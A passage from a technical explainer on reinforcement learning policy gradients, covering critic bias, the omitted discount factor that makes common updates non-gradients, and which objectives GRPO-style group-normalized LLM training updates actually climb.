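- The action probabilities change smoothly with θ. The version with ∇log π also needs every action to have a positive probability.
- The expected return is finite. Nota and Thomas assume that episodes end with probability 1 under every policy they consider. In Sutton and Barto's corridor, a policy that always chose right would move back and forth between the first two squares forever. Tasks without an end need discounting or an average reward per step.
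- The states come from the current policy, and the action values are exact or have substitutes that are right on average, such as observed returns.

When rewards are discounted, the visit frequencies must be discounted too. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) notes that an update without this discount does not properly account for changes in the state distribution.

### What a learned critic changes

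Observed returns are noisy, and Sutton and colleagues considered a learned value function essential for fast learning. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second model, the critic, to estimate values for the policy, which is called the actor.

Errors in the critic do not bias the expected update if the program only subtracts the critic's estimate of the state value from a complete observed return, because the estimate is then a baseline and averages out. But many programs also bootstrap, which means they use the critic's estimate in place of rewards from later in the episode. Errors in that estimate can bias the expected update.

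Suppose the bus now gives a reward of 0.3. At (0, 0), cycling is worth 0.5, so the slope in θ₁ is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.05. Suppose also that the critic still values cycling at 0.2, which it learned when the app boarded the express on only 20% of its visits, and that only this estimate is out of date. The expected update in θ₁ is then 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.025. This makes the app go to the station less often, so the critic has fewer rides from which to learn the new value.

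J is still a fixed function of θ here, but the expected update also depends on the critic. Two apps with identical θ and different critics have different expected updates, and each critic depends on its own training history. Su and colleagues analyze how critic errors bias the actor's updates and how each change in the actor shifts the values the critic is supposed to learn. Their error bounds, which assume among other things that the critic can represent the true values, include a term for critic error. That term is zero when a setting called λ equals 1. The program then uses complete observed returns, with the critic only as a baseline, but other errors remain, such as those from reusing data.

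*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact term that the critic-based update leaves out. For each state-action pair, the slope of the visit frequency is multiplied by the critic's inconsistency, and the products are summed. Exact action values make this term zero, so the slope is needed only when the values are wrong. In the example, the critic's value for cycling is 0.2, but its correct values for the two trains imply 0.5, an inconsistency of 0.3. The frequency of cycling has a slope of 0.25, so the missing term is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is the gap between −0.025 and +0.05.

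Wen and colleagues trained a second critic to estimate this correction. In a simulated building with four rooms, the corrected method and the usual actor-critic reached similar final returns, but the usual method needed over 150,000 more steps to get there. The comparison used only three runs per method.

An imperfect critic can still give an unbiased update. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) describes an exact critic as sufficient but not necessary for this. Sutton and colleagues had already proved that an approximate critic gives the exact gradient if its gradient with respect to its parameters matches ∇log π and its squared error on the current policy's data is at a local minimum. The remaining errors then cancel in the update. Wen and colleagues point out that nonlinear critics, such as neural networks, don't meet the matching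 requirement.

Training the critic to completion does not fix the problem if the critic lacks information. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, solved a control problem in which a hidden variable pushes an observed one. The policy has one parameter, the gain, which sets how hard it pushes back. The best gain is 1.649, but with a fully trained critic given only the observed variable, the expected update is zero at 24.79, where the cost is 35% higher. In all six simulated runs that started at the best gain, the learner moved away from it, reaching about 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. With a critic given both variables, the expected update is zero at 1.649. Using more observed rewards before relying on the critic also moved the zero-update point back to the best gain.

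The current gain alone determines Gözel's critic, so the history problem from the commuter's example does not arise. Because the gain is the only parameter, the expected update is the slope of a fixed function. But that function has its maximum at a gain of 24.79, so it cannot be the expected return.

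## Leaving out a discount factor: an update that is the gradient of no function

In the two-step task, every reward counted in full. Many reinforcement learning programs instead multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end and makes estimates less noisy, because distant, unpredictable rewards matter less.

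The discounted expected return, J_γ(θ), is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with the first step numbered 0. It is a fixed function in the same sense as J. Its gradient is the average over episodes of

Σ_t γ^t · Q_γ(s_t, a_t) · ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

This formula discounts twice. The action value Q_γ discounts each reward by how long after the action it arrives. The outer factor γ^t discounts the action's whole contribution by how late in the episode the action occurs, because J_γ gives less weight to later rewards. Common implementations keep the discount inside Q_γ but leave out γ^t.

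There is a practical reason to leave out the outer factor. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2012) derives versions of two popular algorithms that include it, and finds that their updates shrink rapidly toward zero as an episode goes on. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has a weight of 0.7%, so most of the collected data has little effect on the updates.

The update without the outer factor is not the gradient of J_γ. Nota and Thomas used the two-step task as a counterexample to prove that, in general, it is not the gradient of any other function either, so training with it does not generally follow the gradient of a fixed objective.

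### The update in the two-step task

The only reward in this task is the 1 for boarding the express, which comes one step after the choice at the front door. The discounted objective is therefore J_γ = γ · σ(θ₁) · σ(θ₂). Writing σ′ for the slope of σ, the update without the outer factor is

F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

The choice at the door gets a discounted reward because the express comes a step later. At the station the reward is immediate, so nothing is discounted. The gradient of J_γ has another γ in the second component, which is the missing outer factor. At (0, 0) with γ = 0.5, the three candidates are:

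| | Slope in θ₁ | Slope in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted return, J | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Discounted return, J_γ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Update without the outer factor, F | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

F agrees with J_γ about the door and with J about the station.

### The symmetry test

F assigns a direction to every point in parameter space, so it is a vector field. There is a simple test for whether a smooth vector field is a gradient. If F is the gradient of f, then F₁ is the slope of f in θ₁ and F₂ is its slope in θ₂. The rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ must then equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, because both are the mixed second derivative of f, which is the same in either order of differentiation.

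For the app, these two rates are

∂F₁/∂θ₂ = γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

∂F₂/∂θ₁ = σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

The mismatch is (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). Since σ′ is positive everywhere, this is zero only when γ = 1. At (0, 0) it is about 0.031 for γ = 0.5 and 0.0006 for γ = 0.99. When γ < 1, the test fails at every point, so no function has F as its gradient, even within a small region of parameter space.

Summing the update around a closed loop gives the same result. The sum of a gradient along a path equals the change in the function's value between the two ends, so the sum around a loop must be zero. In this example, γ = 0.5 and the loop is a square along which the two action-1 probabilities, p₁ and p₂, each go from 0.5 to 0.9 and back. A small move adds γp₂ times the change in p₁ plus p₁ times the change in p₂.

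| Leg | Sum of F | Sum of the gradient of J |
|---|---|---|
| Raise p₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, with p₂ = 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Raise p₂ from 0.5 to 0.9, with p₁ = 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Lower p₁ from 0.9 to 0.5, with p₂ = 0.9 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Lower p₂ from 0.9 to 0.5, with p₁ = 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.08 | 0 |

If F were the gradient of a fixed function, that function's value would be 0.08 higher after the app returned to exactly the same policy. A fixed function has only one value at each point, so F is not the gradient of any function.

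Training on F does not go around this loop, because both components of F are positive everywhere, so the app keeps raising both probabilities and approaches the best policy. F is the gradient of p₁^γ · p₂ (√p₁ · p₂ at γ = 0.5) multiplied by p₁^(1−γ), so the two always point in the same direction. With very small steps, the app therefore follows the same path as gradient ascent on that function, at a different speed. With two parameters, a function whose gradient points in the same direction as the update exists near any point where the update is not zero, but with three or more there may be none. An update can therefore be the gradient of no function and still consistently improve one, as F does in this task.

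### The missing change in visits

Nota and Thomas trace the mismatch to the visit frequencies. Their Lemma 4.3 rewrites the update as

F = Σ_s d_γ(s) · ∇V_γ(s),

where V_γ(s) is the discounted value of state s. The weight d_γ(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. For the app, the door has weight 1 and value γp₁p₂, and the station has weight (1 − γ)p₁ and value p₂.

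Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, later showed that the same weights and values add up to the undiscounted return:

J = Σ_s d_γ(s) · V_γ(s).

For the app this is γp₁p₂ + (1 − γ)p₁p₂ = p₁p₂, as it should be. The product rule then splits the gradient of J in two:

∇J = Σ_s d_γ(s) · ∇V_γ(s) + Σ_s V_γ(s) · ∇d_γ(s).

The first sum is F. The second is the effect of θ on the visit frequencies, and the update leaves it out. At (0, 0) with γ = 0.5, the θ₁ component of the second sum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is the difference between F's 0.0625 and J's 0.125.

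The policy gradient theorem has no ∇d(s) term either, but its action values already include the benefit of reaching better states. Discounting removes part of that benefit. At γ = 0.5, the app at the door gets credit for only half of what the station is worth, but the update at the station counts a good choice there in full.

This also explains the failed symmetry test. Differentiating F a second time gives a symmetric term with second derivatives of V_γ and another term that multiplies the change in visits by the change in value. For the app, raising θ₁ brings more visits to the station and so increases the update in θ₂ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) more than raising θ₂ increases the update in θ₁. The learner's influence on its own data therefore affects the expected update, so averaging over more episodes would remove the noise but not this asymmetry.

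### Exact updates that approach the worst policy

The biased update still finds the best policy in the two-step task, but Nota and Thomas constructed a second example in which it approaches the worst one. A single parameter θ sets the probability p = σ(θ) of action 1 in every state, and γ = 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The discounted return is J₀ = 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is J₁ = 198p − 99. Both are highest when the policy always takes action 1. But the expected update is −2p(1 − p), which is negative at every θ.

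The following rewards reproduce these formulas. At the start, action 1 leads to place A and action 2 leads to place B. The episode ends after one more choice.

| State | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | −1 |
| A | +98 | +102 |
| B | −102 | −98 |

Action 1 is the right choice at the start under either objective, since its immediate reward is 2 higher and it leads to a place where rewards are 200 higher. In A and B, the reward for action 2 is 4 higher. But θ controls all three choices, so the app has to trade them off.

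With the outer factor, setting γ = 0 removes the second step from the update. This leaves 2p(1 − p), the slope of J₀, so p rises. With γ = 1, the app gets full credit for reaching A and the update is 198p(1 − p), so p also rises. The common implementation uses γ = 0 inside the action values but gives the second step full weight. It therefore counts the loss of 4 from taking action 1 in A or B, but not the 200 gained by going to A. The total update is 2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p), so p falls.

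The app keeps lowering θ and never stops at a finite value. The probability of action 1 approaches 0, and the returns J₀ and J₁ approach their lowest possible values, −1 and −99. The calculation has no sampling error.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, and with these rewards the update has the wrong sign only for γ below 0.01. Other rewards can cause the problem at ordinary values of γ. If the rewards in A and B are centered on +1.1 and −1.1 instead of +100 and −100, with action 2 still 4 better in both, the update moves toward the worst policy for any γ below about 0.91. The choice of policy then matters much less, because the undiscounted return ranges only from −0.1 to +0.1.

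This example fails for a different reason from the two-step task. With one parameter there are no mixed derivatives to compare, and any continuous update is the derivative of some function, here −2p. Training does climb this fixed function, but the function is highest where both returns are lowest.

### What published algorithms do

To see how common the omission was, Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. These include PPO, TRPO, A3C and SAC, whose papers each had hundreds or thousands of citations. Nota and Thomas checked the pseudocode and several public implementations, and reported that all eight algorithms omit the outer factor. Only one of the eight papers pointed out that the resulting estimate is biased.

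Three papers made claims that Nota and Thomas call clearly erroneous. The A3C paper, for example, described its update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected discounted return. The SAC paper acknowledged that such methods do not optimize the discounted objective, but said they optimize average reward instead. The symmetry test shows that this is also not true in general. Two more papers presented the correct discounted gradient and then used the update that leaves out a discount factor, without noting the difference. Nota and Thomas considered a sixth paper misleading but not strictly false.

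In October 2026, Nota and Thomas revised the paper, keeping the main result but defining more carefully what it covers. The theorem now concerns the update that an on-policy learner gets by summing over an episode, with exact action values. The revised proof also rules out an objective on any open region of parameter space, however small. In their review of the eight algorithms, they distinguish the formula printed in a paper from what its program does. The formula in the ACER paper matches F under these assumptions, but ACER also reuses old data, and not every update in its program estimates F. The same is true of TD3, which samples states from a store of past experience. Such programs may have no objective either, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

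The result is also about what can happen in general, and it does not apply to many tasks. When γ = 1, F is the gradient of J. When episodes last one step, the outer factor is γ⁰ = 1, so leaving it out changes nothing. When actions don't affect which states come next, changing the policy doesn't change how often each state is visited, so the update has no such change to ignore. A surrogate objective built from one fixed batch, such as the frozen-sample loss, does have a gradient.

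### The average-reward reading

One defense of the common update is that it optimizes something more useful than J_γ. Thomas observed that without the outer discount factor, the update gives late states as much weight as early ones, much as if it were maximizing average reward per step in a task that never ends.

He tested this on a task in which the state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The reward is highest when the action equals the current state, but the policy has to aim for the same number θ in every state. With no discounting, the best θ is 0.5. With γ = 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on the first few steps, and the best θ for J_γ is only about 0.01. The algorithms with the outer factor moved to the new optimum when γ changed. Those without it stayed near 0.5, a value most users would probably prefer.

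That task is favorable to the common update because the state rises by 0.01 whatever the policy does. Thomas proved that the biased algorithms follow the natural gradient of average reward (a gradient rescaled to measure distance between policies instead of parameters) whenever

Σ_s V(s) · ∇d(s) = 0,

with d(s) here the long-run share of time spent in s. This condition says that the changes in visits, weighted by value, cancel out. It holds when the policy has no influence on its states, and there is no reason to expect it when the policy does. The reading also has little to offer for episodic tasks. In the long run an episode that has ended stays ended, so the long-run average reward is zero for every policy.

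### Treating the bias as a small error

Nota instead defended F as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The error is the missing sum over ∇d_γ, and he proved that its size is at most a constant times (1 − γ). For the app at (0, 0), the error in θ₁ falls from 0.0625 at γ = 0.5 to 0.00125 at γ = 0.99, which is 1% of the true slope.

If a program raises γ toward 1 during training, the error vanishes. Nota's theorem requires step sizes that shrink at a standard rate, with 1 − γ shrinking at least as fast. The expected return then converges and its gradient goes to zero, the same guarantee that ordinary gradient ascent has. The theorem does not cover a program that keeps γ at 0.99, because a small error remains at every step. The constant in the bound can also be large, because it grows with the number of states and the length of the episode.

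More recent work keeps γ fixed. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) proves that for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state, the biased update still reaches the best possible return as long as every state has some chance of being the starting state. This does not contradict the worst-policy example, because the three choices there share one parameter. When each state has its own parameters, giving a state too much or too little weight changes how fast the app learns there but doesn't force a compromise in other states. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues) makes a similar point about replayed data, which it treats as a change in the starting states. If a policy can do as well as possible from every state, changing the starting states leaves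 the best policy the same.

The biased update can even be faster than the corrected one. For one standard kind of tabular policy, Wang and colleagues derived the long-run ratio of the biased update's remaining error to the corrected update's. They confirmed on small tasks that this ratio can be above or below 1, depending on where episodes start. They have no proof that the biased update finds the best policy with neural networks, which share parameters across states. In their three test environments, the biased update sometimes learned faster at low discount factors, though the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings on a cliff-walking task. The two became more alike as γ approached 1.

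### Why the omission works in practice

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, looked for an explanation by running PPO on simulated robots. They measured performance by undiscounted return, as most practitioners do, and left out the outer factor. In theory, the critic should then use γ = 1. Of the five values they tried, from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually did worse.

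Lower noise explains part of this. To look for other causes, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic one step at a time, so that noise from the distant future mattered less, and then gave it extra transitions sampled from each state. With γ = 0.99 the extra data generally helped or did no harm, as expected, but with γ = 1 it significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. They concluded that a critic finds it harder to learn a useful internal representation when it has to predict rewards over a longer horizon. Discounting may therefore reduce a learned critic's errors by more than the bias it introduces.

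They also built tasks in which the outer factor matters more, flipping the sign of the reward after a certain time step so that late experience is a poor guide to early choices. When the goal was the discounted return, the update with the outer factor performed better. The success of the common update thus seems to depend on the agent learning similar things from early and late experience. However, Nota and Thomas list the precise reason for its effectiveness as an open question.

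### Discounting in language-model training

This problem doesn't arise in most language-model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that "nearly all LLM training frameworks set γ = 1", and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this common practice. An answer has a finite number of tokens, so the total reward is finite without discounting. With γ = 1, the outer factor is 1 at every token, so leaving it out has no effect.

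*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, however, that several implementations of training from human feedback estimate advantages with a γ slightly below 1 to reduce noise. Even this small difference can matter over a long answer. At γ = 0.999, an estimator that uses complete returns multiplies a reward 5,000 tokens away by 0.007.

Discounting is also still used to train agents that work through many rounds of tool calls. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer applications. One of them, GiGPO, has a default γ of 0.95. With the 35-billion-parameter model, it completed 41% of tasks on the larger of two test sets, while a standard method that used only the final outcome completed 67%. Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's poor results mainly to its discount factor. Their own method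 discounts the return at each turn starting from that turn and applies no outer factor, so a γ below 1 would produce the kind of update that Nota and Thomas analyzed. They tried a γ below 1 and found that it led to shorter attempts and failures on hard tasks. Setting γ = 1 gave better results at all three model sizes they tested.

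## A language-model training run: which function group-normalized updates climb

Setting γ = 1 avoids the problem of the missing discount factor, but the most widely used algorithms for language models rescale the rewards before each update, which can change the function that the updates climb. A typical run uses prompts, such as math problems, and an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on the finished text, so we can treat a whole answer as one action. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. For each prompt, p depends only on θ, so the average of p over the prompts is a fixed function of θ, the expected return J.

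### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Multiply each answer's score by its ∇log π, average over the group, and move θ in that direction.

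If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Normalizing gives each right answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group mean replaces the critic, which is usually about as large as the policy model. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average ∇log π of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is no update. Using an 8-billion-parameter model's recorded solve rates on the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would produce no update.

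### From answer weights to a function of p

Davis and Recht worked out which function such updates climb. Take one answer in the group, and let s be the number of right answers among the other G − 1. The answer's weight in the update depends only on s and on whether the answer itself is right. Call the weight b_s if it is right and a_s if it is wrong. The model sampled the other answers independently, so for a given s these two weights act like two ordinary rewards. By the log-derivative trick, the answer's average contribution is

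b_s · ∇p + a_s · ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) · ∇p.

The number s follows a binomial distribution, with G − 1 trials and success probability p. Averaging over s gives

expected update = w(p) · ∇p, where w(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) · P(s).

The weight w(p) is a polynomial in p, so it is the derivative of some function h, and the chain rule gives w(p) · ∇p = ∇h(p). The expected update over a collection of prompts is therefore the gradient of the average of h(p). This update passes the symmetry test for any number of parameters because θ affects each prompt's weight only through that prompt's p.

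| Method | Weight w(p) | Function h(p) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | p |
| Rejection sampling | (1 − (1 − p)^G) / p | close to log p |
| GRPO | close to 1/√(p(1 − p)) | close to 2·arcsin√p |

For REINFORCE, b_s = 1 and a_s = 0, so h(p) = p. Subtracting the group mean makes b_s − a_s equal to (G − 1)/G for every s. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the usual condition on baselines. Here, however, that only scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) both point out. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it still climbs the average success rate.

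Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π over the right ones. If no answer is right, it skips the prompt. Otherwise, the average has expected value ∇log p = ∇p/p. The probability of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^G, and multiplying this probability by the expected value gives the weight in the table.

GRPO's division approximately multiplies ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2·arcsin√p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same function, also for fresh samples, and shows that other adjustments correspond to functions of p too. For example, multiplying GRPO's updates by the share of wrong answers, which puts more weight on hard prompts, gives approximately the function arcsin√p + √(p(1 − p)).

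### Why group size changes the function

Sampling more answers per prompt makes the estimate less noisy in both plain REINFORCE and rejection sampling, but in rejection sampling it also changes the function that the updates climb. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the weight is 1 with one answer, 7.7 with eight and 47 with 64, and it approaches 100 as G grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately in its MaxRL algorithm, where more samples bring the objective closer to log p. Davis and Recht also show how to climb log p exactly, by sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of right answers.

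With groups of two, GRPO climbs the ordinary success rate. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the scores are +1 and −1. If both are right or both are wrong, both scores are zero. The difference b_s − a_s is therefore 1 whether the other answer is right or wrong, so w(p) = 1 and h(p) = p. The arcsine appears only as groups get larger.

Very hard and very easy prompts need larger groups to approach the limiting gradient. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces 93% of that gradient at a success rate of p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05, where reaching 95% takes a group of 69. In their simulation with groups of eight, 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient came from prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 14.3% without the division by standard deviation. For very large groups on the Big-Math problems, they calculate shares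 of 24.7% with the division and 13.9% without it.

Programs also usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings h closer to p, so the choice of constant affects which function the updates climb.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and fills the batch with other prompts. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so replacing them scales every prompt's expected contribution up by the same factor and leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged.

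Gong and colleagues derive the group size that makes the gradient estimate most accurate for a fixed total number of answers, where larger groups mean fewer prompts. Their update does not divide by the standard deviation, so changing the group size does not change the objective. In GRPO, it would change h as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

### Two prompts and two models

Every increasing h ranks models in the same order when there is only one prompt, but the rankings can differ when there are several. Suppose model A solves a hard prompt 10% of the time and an easier one 60% of the time, while model B solves them 1% and 75% of the time. B has the higher expected return, with an average success rate of 38% compared with 35% for A. But A scores higher on the arcsine objective, since the sum of 2·arcsin√p is 2.42 for A and 2.29 for B.

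The next table uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, with no constant added to the standard deviation. Model A has a higher h than model B on the hard prompt and a lower h on the easier one.

| Group size | A's gain on the hard prompt | A's loss on the easier prompt | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 | B |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.29 | B |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.31 | B |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | A |
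| Very large | 0.44 | 0.32 | A |

Doubling the group size from 16 to 32 to reduce noise therefore reverses the ranking of A and B. GRPO never compares the two, but the same weights determine how each update trades progress on one prompt against progress on another.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. If the model can represent a perfect policy and training finds the global maximum, every increasing h yields a model that answers every prompt correctly. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better option depends on the task. They see no reason to prefer any h over plain p, though they allow that h may affect the course of training.

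That qualification matters because real runs are finite. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had its own parameter, so the model could have solved them all. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without dividing by the standard deviation. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, since the standard deviation is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles an update. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, warns that comparing objectives at the same learning rate can make a longer step look like a better objective.

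Differences were larger in the MaxRL experiments. On a maze task, a method that climbs p did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL with four. On four math benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and its sampling was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient when a perfect checker picked out the right answers. These results do not show that the function closest to log p is always best. Zheng argues that the best choice depends on the evaluation measure, how easily each prompt's success rate can change, and noise.

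No choice of h helps with a prompt that the model never solves (p = 0), because there are no correct answers to reinforce. In the Big-Math data, the model failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems.

### When one answer affects another's reward

The derivation of h assumes that an answer's reward does not depend on the rest of its group. Some newer reward rules break this assumption, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the others, to keep the model's output varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean changes the objective under such rules.

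In one example, two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples if they are different. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. Subtracting the group mean leaves zero in both cases, so the bonus has no effect on the update.

The true gradient of the group's average reward credits each answer with its own reward plus its effect on the other answers' rewards. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a group of G answers, GRPO weights this effect by −1/(G − 1) instead of +1, so it penalizes an answer for raising the others' rewards. They also show that when two answers can affect each other's rewards unequally, GRPO's update may not be the gradient of any function.

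A 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. An update with the correct weight lowered the error to 0.08.

### Reusing a batch

So far, each update has used fresh samples. Generating long answers takes a lot of compute, so many programs take several steps on each batch. After the first step, the answers come from an older policy than the one being updated.

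*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), known as TRPO, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) of Schulman and colleagues handle this with a surrogate objective. The program multiplies each action's advantage by its importance weight (the ratio of its new probability to its old one) and averages over the old data. Including the old policy's return as a constant, as *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) does, the surrogate is

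L(θ) = J(θ_old) + Σ_s d_old(s) · Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · A_old(s, a),

where d_old(s) is the old policy's visit frequency and A_old(s, a) is its advantage. The exact formula for J, the performance difference lemma, has the new policy's visit frequencies in place of d_old. The surrogate therefore has the same value and slope as J at θ_old, but generally differs from J elsewhere.

In the commuter's two-step task, suppose the program collects data with both action-1 probabilities at 0.5. Cycling then has an advantage of 0.25 at the front door, and the express has an advantage of 0.5 at the station, which the app reaches on half of all mornings. The surrogate works out to

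L = 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂ − 0.25,

while J = p₁p₂. Both equal 0.25 at the start, and they have the same slopes there. If the probabilities move to (0.9, 0.1), L is still 0.25, but J has fallen to 0.09. At (0.95, 0.1), L has risen to 0.275 and J is only 0.095, so a program could increase its surrogate while losing more than half of its return.

The difference J − L is (p₁ − 0.5)(p₂ − 0.5), the error from using the old visit frequencies. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that the surrogate accounts for the first point where the new policy departs from the old one, but not for later departures. Here, L uses the value the trip to the station would have if the app still chose the express half the time.

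TRPO limits how far the policy can move on each batch, measured by the distance between the old and new action probabilities. This keeps the policy where the surrogate approximates J well, but each new batch still produces a new surrogate for the same J.

GRPO's published formula has the same problem because it applies the ratio to each token, and changing early tokens changes what the model writes later. A ratio for the whole answer would avoid this. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) write the surrogate for that case as the change in p divided by the old policy's standard deviation. For a single prompt, this surrogate rises whenever p rises. Across prompts, however, each prompt's weight still comes from the old policy until the program collects a new batch.

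### Clipping

PPO and GRPO use clipping in place of TRPO's explicit limit. The program chooses an interval for the ratio, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a favorable action's ratio goes above 1.2, raising it further adds nothing to the surrogate. The same applies to lowering an unfavorable action's ratio below 0.8. Changes in the harmful direction still count in full. For the commuter, this gives:

| (p₁, p₂) | J | Surrogate | Clipped surrogate |
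|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Clipping correctly makes the move to (0.9, 0.1) look bad. It also removes any gain from moving beyond (0.6, 0.6) with this batch, although J is much higher at (0.9, 0.9). To reach that point, the program has to collect new data and build new surrogates.

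Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, because every ratio is then exactly 1, so the results about h apply. From the second step on the same batch, the expected update depends on both θ and the policy that collected the batch. The DeepSeekMath run made only one update per batch, so its clipping rule should never have become active.

In some cases, clipping makes little difference to the end point. Gao and colleagues simulated clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch. The final policies stayed within 0.074 of those predicted without clipping, measured by the total difference in answer probabilities. By the same measure, the end points of GRPO and their corrected method were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. They explain that a policy at a stable end point stops changing, so its ratios stay at 1. But the simulations used small sets of possible answers, and one can infer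 little from an end point about the path of a run that stops early.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods never check whether an update improved the policy. Their method compares the average reward of each new batch with that of recent batches, then reinforces or counteracts the previous update. They report consistent gains on math, code and tool use. But the correction depends on recent rewards, so two runs that reach the same θ by different paths can have different expected updates.

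### Answer length and the penalty term

The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in that answer. Davis and Recht's derivation omits this division. When it is included, the expected update no longer equals ∇p multiplied by a function of p.

Suppose a model has two parameters. One sets the probability of a right answer, and the other sets the probability that an answer has 100 tokens instead of 200. Correctness and length are independent, and the program subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The expected update to the length parameter is always zero, since length does not affect correctness. But the expected update to the correctness parameter is twice as large when all answers have 100 tokens as when all have 200. The correctness update therefore depends on the length parameter, while the length update does not depend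 on the correctness parameter. This means the overall update fails the symmetry test and is not the gradient of any function, although it still raises the probability of a right answer.

In real answers, correctness and length are often related, and dividing by length can then favor behavior that earns no reward. If the group mean is 0.25, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0025 per token and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00025. The update therefore penalizes the long answer less per token, although both answers have a reward of zero. Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and El Mansouri and colleagues credit it with stabilizing the length of the model's reasoning.

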